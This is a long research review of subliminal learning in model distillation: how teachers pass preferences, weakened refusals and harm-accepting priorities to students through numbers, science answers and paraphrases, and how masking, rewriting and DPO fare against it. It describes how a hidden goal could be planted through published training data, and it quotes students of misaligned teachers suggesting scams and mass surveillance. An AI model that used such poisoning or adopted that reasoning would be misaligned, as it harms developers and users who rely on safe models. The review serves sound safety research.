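A student can move towards the teacher's weights without acquiring the teacher's trait. But suppose the teacher got the trait from one small gradient step on some loss, such as a penalty for not naming owls. Then $\Delta$ points in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, and the student's step reduces the same loss by about $\eta\varepsilon\|J\Delta\|^2$.

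A model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose its numerical output is $a + b$ and its fondness for owls is $b$. The teacher's $b$ is raised by 0.1, so its numerical output also rises by 0.1. The student is trained only on that output. Gradient descent raises the student's $a$ and $b$ by 0.05 each, so that their sum rises by 0.1. The student has therefore acquired half of the teacher's added fondness for owls from purely numerical data. If the numerical output had depended only on $a$, the teacher's numbers would not have changed, and neither would the student's fondness for owls.

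Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes, the network has extra outputs that play no part in the task and change during the teacher's training only because they share inner layers with the digit outputs. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label, and can then recognise digits. Hinton and colleagues' student learned about 3s from pictures of other digits but, unlike this one, had the teacher's probabilities for 3.

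How much of a trait passes to the student depends on how much of the teacher's change shows in the outputs the student imitates. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this on both ordinary and quantum networks. When a student imitated a teacher's extra outputs on noise, it recognised digits almost as well as the teacher. In a harder test, they trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student imitated only the teacher's answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up 41 per cent of the teacher's confusion on average, but two convolutional networks, which are designed for images, picked up almost none.

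The theorem covers a single small step from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps will also move the student towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen varied how fast the teacher learned and found that the student improved as the teacher became more accurate, but got worse once the teacher's weights had moved too far from the start. Strictly speaking, the owl experiment also lies outside the theorem, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

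### Why the starting point matters

If the student starts from different weights, it has its own Jacobian, $J_S$, while the teacher's outputs changed according to the teacher's Jacobian, $J_T$. The dot product becomes $\Delta \cdot J_S^\top J_T\Delta$, which can be negative. In the two-weight example, a student whose numerical output is $a - b$ would match the teacher's higher output by raising $a$ and lowering $b$, which would weaken its preference for owls. The student would also have to learn every other difference in how the two models generate numbers, and these could easily outweigh the difference due to owls.

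The first experiments fitted this account. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the trait to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only different models that passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model partway through its training. The abstract of the *Nature* version therefore limits the claim to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

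Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this condition is not absolute. They used Pythia, a family of small base models whose versions differ in their initial weights or in the order of their pretraining text. Teachers again wrote numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain of those students over their own controls.

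| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Most, but not all, of the effect disappears when the models differ. The largest gain in the last row was 61.1 points, so the effect can be strong in a particular case even though it is typically weak. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice. Traits can also pass between different model families, more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

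In on-policy distillation, by contrast, students acquired the teacher's preference whether or not they shared its initial weights, and sharing them gave no consistent advantage. But these students were trained on the teacher's probabilities, including those for animal names, even though the text contained no animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply. Much of the transfer was therefore not subliminal in the original sense.

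### Which tokens carry the trait

Schrodi and colleagues traced the trait's effect on the teacher's numbers to divergence tokens, positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. For example, a model without an owl prompt might give 417 a probability of 0.41 and 482 a probability of 0.39. If the owl prompt reverses those probabilities, 482 becomes the most likely number. At most other positions, the prompt doesn't change the top choice.

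Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when they trained only on divergence tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these tokens out of training removed the effect. Divergence tokens can be rare. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that they made up about 2 per cent of positions in ordinary answers from two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm.

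Zur and colleagues proposed that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, so that making a number more likely also makes its animal more likely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after excluding the entangled numbers. But individual numbers can matter. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Long and Paulo trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher. They estimated which numbers made the model more likely to name elephants and which made it less likely, then left the second group out of the loss. This changed the model's reported favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model that started from different random weights.

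Researchers disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its replies, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, which suggests that the trait depends on patterns within each list rather than on which numbers the teacher favours. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These artificial lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5 to 36 per cent in models from another family, OLMo, so what carries the trait probably varies from model to model.

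### A single direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the evidence of a trait lies, but not how a student turns slightly unusual numbers into a love of owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that it learns a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in one direction. Let $h(s, x)$ be the activations for system prompt $s$ and request $x$. The teacher's vector is the average difference that the trait prompt makes:

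$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

The student's vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the activations under a neutral prompt. During training, this vector became increasingly similar to the teacher's vector, while a control student's changes stayed almost unrelated to the teacher's vector.

The researchers then intervened on each vector. When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. When they added the vector to a teacher without that prompt, the teacher passed on the trait. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model produced the trait without any fine-tuning, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the student's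 trait-related behaviour. These tests are much stronger evidence than the similarity between the vectors, but the remaining behaviour shows that one direction isn't the full explanation.

This account also fills the gap in the theorem. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, but if it acts like a constant vector added to the activations, a small change to the weights can have nearly the same effect. The student can then learn that change from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared the change in 30 students with the effect of the teacher's prompt. The two were fairly well aligned (a cosine similarity of 0.63, where 1 means the same direction), and the students moved 26 per cent of the way towards the prompted teacher.

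Blank and colleagues could also predict which traits would transfer. Among 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference for those whose vector changed the original model's stated preference. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change the stated preference, and no student acquired a preference for those animals. The account also explains the base-model condition. A vector for cats changes what the model says about animals and has side effects on unrelated choices such as numbers. The filter removes what relates to animals but leaves the side effects, which differ from model to model.

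Liu and colleagues connect this direction with the training text. For a reply $r$ to a request $x$, they measure how much more likely the trait prompt makes it than a neutral prompt does:

$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{trait}}, x) - \log P(r \mid s_{\text{neutral}}, x)$$

The average of $G$ over the teacher's own replies is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. This means the teacher's data must favour the trait on average, even if many single replies favour its opposite. The researchers checked whether replies with a larger $G$ moved the student further toward the trait. For single training steps, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained ten students on groups of replies with similar values of $G$, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over many replies would raise the correlation anyway, but the result is consistent with a weak signal that accumulates.

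The researchers also penalised the student during training for drifting too far in the trait's direction. This cut misaligned answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent with little loss of accuracy on the numbers task. The result is good evidence that the drift causes much of the behaviour. Because the direction has to be measured first, a developer could use this method only for a trait it already suspected.

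### Whether the method of fine-tuning creates the effect

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and their shared dimension $r$, the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

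The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt. The trait had become tied to the prompt used throughout training. This makes it less likely to appear by accident but also harder to find, because a tester who uses a different system prompt could miss it.

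Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues have since produced it by training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not necessary. But their model had only 160 million parameters, and the failures with much larger models are still evidence against a strong effect in them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its fine-tuning service trained the GPT-4.1 students in the original study. If LoRA does make the effect stronger, developers with few chips are more exposed to it, since they have the most reason to use a method that needs less compute.

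### Refusals weakened by degrees

Refusals matter far more for safety than a taste for owls. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher's weakened refusals carry over to a student through harmless data. As in SafeSteer, they found the direction in each teacher's activations associated with refusing, but subtracted it instead of adding it. The more they subtracted, the more often the teacher complied with harmful requests.

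The teachers, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts at each strength. Students that started from the same models as their teachers trained on these answers using LoRA, while control students trained on the unaltered teachers' answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 judged everyone's replies to 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is the student's increase in unsafe answers divided by the teacher's:

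$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{control student}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{unaltered teacher}}$$

| Amount subtracted | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | — | 1% | 2% | — |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
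| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama students stayed close to the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. The Qwen students got steadily worse. With 100 prompts, their first step from 6 to 12 per cent could be chance, but the step to 25 per cent is very unlikely to be. A developer whose teacher model has badly damaged refusals could therefore pass on a quarter to three-fifths of the damage, even if the training data contained no harmful requests.

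It is less certain that this was subliminal. The prompts were harmless, but a teacher that refuses less may give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly in ordinary answers, and a student could learn that style from the content of the answers. König and colleagues removed only repetitive and failed answers. They also didn't test a teacher altered in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance of the teacher harms its students. The result is equally unwelcome to a developer either way, but the explanation affects whether better filtering would help.

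### What happens as the data grows

More data normally makes a better student, but it can also pass on the teacher's traits more accurately. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals and trained students on different amounts of the numbers it generated. The teacher's preferred animal stood out above all the others in the student's answers for only two of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. Small amounts of data often produced a preference for a related animal instead, such as lions when the teacher preferred tigers.

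The number of unique examples mattered as well as the amount of training. Among students trained on 60,000 rows in total, including repeats, those with more unique rows acquired the trait more strongly. This fits the account in which each reply gives weak and noisy evidence of the teacher's trait.

Harmful traits grew too. An evil system prompt for the teacher, again with only numbers for the student, gave these rates of unsafe answers to 300 questions:

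| Training data | Rate according to AI judges | Rate according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 examples | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 examples | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 examples | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The students suggested online scams as a way to make quick money and mass surveillance as a way to rule the world. Yet they began replies to plainly harmful requests with a refusal such as "Sorry" about as often as before. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed most of the change, and a test on a small pilot dataset would have underestimated it.

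In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that, with this method, reusing a few hundred different texts many times gave about 90 per cent of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

### Success and failure in other open models

Researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used is unavailable. In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues reported a reproduction with three open-weight models. Subliminal learning clearly occurred in Qwen2.5-7B, was weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and was almost absent in Ministral 8B. The researchers don't know why Ministral differs.

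Even in Qwen, students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that 10,000 examples may be too few to separate the intended animal from related ones, which could explain this. Qwen students that did acquire a preference for an animal also became less reliable in general. Only about half of their answers simply named an animal as asked, compared with about 99 per cent for the control.

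Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than those for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Students of such teachers also declined less often to name a favourite politician, which Qwen otherwise does 20 to 25 per cent of the time. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers. Single digits worked better than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less information about the trait. This may be because the signal was concentrated in fewer tokens.

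Traits can pass through unrelated data, but researchers can't yet predict which models are resistant. A preference for a particular animal may transfer in one model but not in another. Most of the traits tested were simple preferences set by a system prompt, and a trait built into a model over months of training could behave differently.

### Copied models and shared open weights

Claude's weights are not public, so Moonshot and Alibaba cannot start from them, and they pretrained their own base models separately. Subliminal transfer from Claude to Kimi or Qwen should therefore be much weaker than in the owl experiment, where the teacher and student shared a base model. Some uncertainty remains because Anthropic counted millions of exchanges, and Dong and colleagues found that even the weaker effects between model families grew with more data. A student can also learn values from the content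 of a teacher's answers, even without shared weights.

A company that distills its own models is more exposed to this risk. If the specialists that taught DeepSeek's V4 came from the same base model as their student, as would be natural, an unwanted trait in one specialist had a good chance of spreading to the student. A company that trains each new version on text from the last could pass on a trait in the same way, though less reliably if it pretrains each version from scratch. But a company that distills its own models can inspect the teacher.

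Open weights extend the problem to developers who have never dealt with each other. Fudan University's article cited a count of more than 113,000 models built from Qwen. Any two that started from the same Qwen base model meet the condition, which probably still holds if their post-training differed. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from each of two differently trained versions of OLMo 3 helped predict the other version's outputs. A developer's model could therefore pick up a trait from a dataset of harmless code that a stranger generated with another model built from the same base.

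Oskar Hollinsworth, an engineer at FAR.AI who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could do this on purpose by giving a model a hidden goal and publishing useful training data from it. If someone fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their model could acquire the goal. He thought accidents were more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's would remove most of this risk, but dataset buyers often do not know which model generated the data. Product names are a poor guide to a model's base, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show, and a company may not disclose that it built its model from someone else's open weights. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and their training data came from as well as how the models behave.

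## How a teacher's values pass through ordinary answers

A developer that distils a competitor's model usually wants worked solutions and code, not lists of numbers, and usually builds its student on a different base model from the teacher's. *Imprinting*, an October 2026 study by Yu-Chien Tang and An-Zi Yen, is much closer to this case than the owl experiments. Tang and Yen trained students on correct answers to science questions and tested whether the students also picked up the teacher's willingness to put people at risk.

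### Two teachers with opposite priorities

The teachers were altered versions of two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Mistral's Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The researchers made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each, using the same 22 unfinished sentences. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk is gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to go ahead.

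The training also made these preferences hard to dislodge. Let $x$ be the start of a sentence, $y^+$ the ending the researchers wanted, $y^-$ the opposite ending, and $h$ the activations at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. At each step, the program searches for a small disturbance $\delta$ to the activations that makes the unwanted ending as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x,\, h+\delta)$$

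It then adjusts the trainable weights $\theta$ to reduce $-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, h+\delta^*)$, which makes the wanted ending $y^+$ more likely despite the disturbance $\delta^*$. The limit $\varepsilon$ was a tenth of the activations' average size.

A control version of each teacher went through the same process with sentences about neutral habits, such as recording distances in metres or feet. The control was necessary because, in an early pilot that trained teachers to agree or disagree with statements, even statements unrelated to safety or personality produced 59 to 68 per cent of the rise in harm acceptance. With the sentences about neutral habits, the control teachers' harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the original models'.

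### A choice between a goal and someone's safety

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) provides the main test. The model plays a manager with a goal and must choose between an option that meets the goal but may hurt people and a safe option that performs worse. In one scenario, the software that runs a delivery fleet can halve delivery times at a 5 per cent risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The scenarios add realistic pressures, such as that the harm is hard to trace, that competitors already accept it, and that the model may be shut down if it misses its targets.

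Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. In a separate set of scenarios, only cheap, replaceable objects are at risk, and control pragmatism is the share in which the model pursues its goal anyway. A model needs a high score on both. When Simhi and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it avoided harm to people 96 per cent of the time but pursued its goal in just 13 per cent of the scenarios where only objects were at risk.

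The unaltered Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6 per cent of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 24.9 per cent and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3 per cent. For the Mistral teachers, the figures were 36.8, 21.2 and 48.0 per cent. The teachers' scores on science, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly, so those tests would have given a developer little reason to prefer one version over another.

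### Correct answers to the same questions

The researchers gave every teacher 16,364 questions in science and related subjects. They kept a question only if all four versions of a teacher, including the control, answered it correctly at least once. They took the first correct answer from each of the unaltered, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions. For the Qwen teachers, this left three training sets with the same 6,943 questions. The sets contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

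The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. None shares a base model with its teachers, but Qwen2.5 comes from the same company as Qwen3, and Ministral from the same company as Mistral-Small. Granite is the strictest test because it is unrelated to either teacher. The table gives each student's harm avoidance in per cent, and the gap in percentage points between the students of the two altered teachers.

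| Teachers | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.6 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
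| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

The altered Qwen teachers were 31.4 points apart, so Granite reproduced three-quarters of that difference even though it had a different base model. The students also got better at answering science questions, as a developer would have wanted. Qwen2.5's score on questions it had not seen rose from 37 per cent to between 55 and 58 per cent, whichever Qwen teacher it had.

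The headline gaps are somewhat higher than those in repeat runs. When the researchers retrained the students twice more with different random seeds, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite. The averages over all three runs are about 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Granite. All these gaps are far too large to be due to chance in the test.

A developer who only tested a student before and after training could easily miss the effect. After learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often than they had before distillation, because learning from any of the Qwen teachers raised their scores. The damage shows only when they are compared with students of the unaltered teacher, and a developer with just one teacher can't make that comparison.

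Transfer from the Mistral teachers was much weaker, and almost absent in Granite. The altered Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, nearly as far as the Qwen teachers, so a smaller difference between the teachers can't be the main reason. The researchers did not identify the main reason. A developer therefore can't predict from a teacher's test scores alone how much of its priorities a given student will pick up.

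Two Granite students listed the same benefits and risks in the delivery scenario but weighed them differently. The harm-accepting teacher's student argued that leading companies already accept the risk, and chose the faster routes. The harm-avoiding teacher's student called even a 5 per cent risk of injury a significant ethical concern, and chose the slower ones. Students of harm-avoiding teachers were also more protective of objects. Granite's control pragmatism was 81.7 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher and 92.7 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one, so part of what it learned was probably general caution.

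Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the students. The teachers refused harmful requests about equally often, so this is weak evidence that refusals don't pass on in this way. The result does show that a good refusal score is a poor predictor of how a model will weigh a goal against someone's safety.

### Masking and rewriting the answers

The researchers tried to remove the effect by excluding divergence tokens from the loss. These are the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two altered teachers disagreed, and they were mostly everyday words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. Excluding them reduced the gap by 29 per cent for Qwen2.5, from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and by 59 per cent for Granite, from 23.5 to 9.5. Excluding the same number of other tokens barely changed Qwen2.5's gap and slightly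 widened Granite's.

The Granite result is convincing, but the Qwen2.5 result is less so, because one of its retrained pairs had a gap of 18.7 points with nothing left out. Masking is also impractical for a company that distils a competitor's model. Finding the divergence tokens requires the predictions of two teachers with opposite priorities, and a customer of a closed model doesn't have the second teacher and usually doesn't have the predictions either.

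Any developer can rewrite a teacher's answers before training on them. The researchers had each of the three original student models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm significantly more often than the harm-accepting teacher's student. The gap between the two Granite students was 22 points with Qwen2.5's paraphrases, 15 with Ministral's and 7 with Granite's own. Qwen2.5 changed the wording only lightly, and nearly two-thirds of the words at divergence positions remained at divergence positions.

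Rewriting also had large effects of its own. In the Qwen2.5 student that learned from the unaltered teacher, harm avoidance ended up 18.6 points above its starting level when Granite had rewritten the answers, but 14.5 points below it when Ministral had. This 33-point difference between rewriters is larger than any gap between teachers in the table. A developer that uses another model to clean a teacher's text may therefore introduce an unknown influence larger than the one it removes.

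### Paraphrases that carry a preference

In a related experiment, the paraphrasing model itself had the trait. For *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify objects. A judge model discarded every paraphrase that did not closely preserve the original meaning. The researchers then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

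These students named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral paraphraser did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for tigers, and found that a single direction in the model's activations again carried the preference.

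Gisler and colleagues also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins, including a sentence that called them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Softened insults can't explain this, since the researchers found only seven among the accepted dolphin paraphrases they checked. But the insults alone may not lower the preference, because when a neutral model paraphrased them, its student named dolphins about as often as before training. The experiment shows that hostile content doesn't always stop a preference from reaching the student. It doesn't show that the preference can overcome content that does change the student's opinion.

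Developers use paraphrasing to clean and extend their data, as Zhipu and Xiaomi apparently did with Claude. But Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, so their experiment didn't test whether attitudes pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a 2025 post, reports transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. Its teachers answered freely instead of paraphrasing, and Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text still contained associations with the subject. The post is therefore better evidence that attitudes pass between different models than that they pass without leaving clues in the text.

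### Safety training after distillation

*Imprinting* also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a way to repair students after distillation. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The paper applied it to students of the unaltered and harm-accepting Qwen teachers, using 5,000 pairs from a public safety dataset.

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | After DPO |
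|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unaltered | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unaltered | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

DPO raised harm avoidance in every student, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the other teachers' students. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm more often than any Granite student had before DPO, including the harm-avoiding teacher's. Its Qwen2.5 student, however, still avoided harm less often than the unaltered teacher's Qwen2.5 student had before DPO. DPO also made Granite less willing to sacrifice objects, so its better score again partly reflects general caution.

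Another 5,000 pairs, written to resemble the test, left differences of about the same size. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from the public safety dataset cut harm avoidance to between 3 and 8 per cent, and all four students then complied with at least 60 per cent of the harmful requests in one refusal test. A developer can't assume that data labelled as safety data will make a student safer, and has to test the student again afterwards.

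### When the teacher writes nothing

The same researchers also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student never sees the teacher's text. They had Qwen2.5 and Granite answer the 6,943 questions themselves, then scored the answers using the Qwen teachers' probabilities. Granite and Qwen split text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the shortest chunks of text that begin and end at token boundaries in both.

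Over three runs, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in an average of 28.4 per cent of scenarios when the harm-accepting teacher did the scoring and 35.8 per cent when the harm-avoiding teacher did. Granite's figures were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent. These gaps of about 7 and 9 points are less than half the average gaps after training on written answers. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different training settings and the researchers did not tune those for the on-policy method. Granite got worse at the science questions in every run.

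Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found much stronger transfer when teacher and student started from the same model. They fine-tuned teachers on bad advice or bad criticism about medicine or sport, then distilled them into students using harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that were coherent but unsafe, false or unhelpful was 6.7 per cent before fine-tuning and 83.3 per cent in the teachers. Among students, it was 57.6 per cent for those trained on the teachers' filtered answers, 71.5 per cent for those also trained on the teachers' full probabilities, and 67.2 per cent for those trained with on-policy distillation.

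Just as much misalignment passed on when Askin and colleagues removed harmful answers from the student's own text before each training step, discarding 15 to 20 per cent of it. This suggests that the transfer does not depend on the teacher rewarding occasional harmful answers. The subject of the prompts mattered more. With mathematics problems, the on-policy rate was only 24.5 per cent, even though the student saw six times as many prompts.

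These results seem to conflict with the reverse KL loss, which largely ignores anything the student never does. The size of a training step resolves the conflict. At a given position, $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$, and $D$ is the reverse divergence. From the gradients in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, the two losses push the student's logit for $v$ upwards by amounts proportional to

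$$\text{forward: } p_T(v)-p_S(v) \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } p_S(v)\left[D-\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}\right]$$

Suppose the student gives one of two possible words a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The forward push is 0.20 and the reverse push is 0.19. If the student gives the word 0.001 and the teacher 0.9, the forward push is 0.90 but the reverse push is only 0.009. On-policy distillation therefore passes on small preferences between words that both models use, but hardly passes on a word the student almost never writes. The divergence tokens in the science answers are mostly everyday words, and the students already chose both safe and harmful options before distillation, so their shift did not require a wholly new behaviour.

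*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* gives an example of the opposite case. It distilled a teacher told to speak only Spanish into a student that answered science questions in English. The student did not pick up Spanish when it trained on its own text with the reverse loss, but it did with most other combinations of text and loss. The teacher may also have helped keep the student in English, since it may favour English when continuing an English sentence, even when told to speak Spanish.

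### Good values compared with bad ones

If good values pass on as readily as bad ones, a carefully trained teacher could make its students safer. Askin and colleagues tested this by reversing their experiment. They misaligned students on a narrow subject, then distilled a well-behaved teacher into them. All three methods brought the students almost back to the original model's level of alignment, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment.

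The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers filtered the misaligned teacher's answers but not the well-behaved teacher's. On-policy distillation gives a fairer comparison, because harmful answers made no difference to it, and it showed the same asymmetry. But these students had undergone extensive safety training before a brief fine-tuning run misaligned them, so they were returning to an earlier state. Askin and colleagues suggest that this may be why they recovered so easily. A student built from a base model has no earlier safety training to return to.

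In *Imprinting*, the altered Qwen teachers passed on harm avoidance more strongly than harm acceptance to all three students, relative to how much each teacher had changed. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 25.7 points less often than the unaltered model, and the harm-avoiding teacher 5.7 points more often. Compared with a Qwen2.5 student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 14.6 points less often when it learned from the harm-accepting teacher and 13.2 points more often when it learned from the harm-avoiding one. Ministral moved 6.1 points down and 9.1 up, and Granite 16.6 down and 6.9 up. With the Mistral teachers, the harm-avoiding version also had the larger effect on Qwen2.5 and Ministral.

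On-policy distillation gave the opposite result for Qwen2.5. The harm-accepting teacher lowered its harm avoidance by 7.1 points, while the harm-avoiding teacher raised it by 0.3. Granite's harm avoidance fell by 6.1 points with the harm-accepting teacher and rose by 3.0 with the harm-avoiding one, which is in line with the larger change in the harm-accepting teacher itself. The evidence is mixed and gives no general reason to think that bad values transfer more easily than good ones.

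### From altered teachers to commercial ones

Companies are unlikely to train a teacher to accept harm so that their competitors' students will too, but ordinary models also differ in their priorities. Among the study's unaltered teachers, Qwen3-32B avoided harm 13.7 points more often than Mistral-Small. All three student models avoided harm more often when taught by Qwen3-32B than by Mistral-Small, by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.7 for both Ministral and Granite. This suggests that students can also pick up priorities that nobody set out to transfer. The evidence is weaker than the main experiment's, because the two teachers also differ in style and ability.

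Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. Kini and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled students gave stereotyped answers to 10.5 per cent of neutrally worded prompts, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary assistants. They suggested that the teacher may have passed on its biases, but their comparison can't confirm this because it didn't include students of a less biased teacher.

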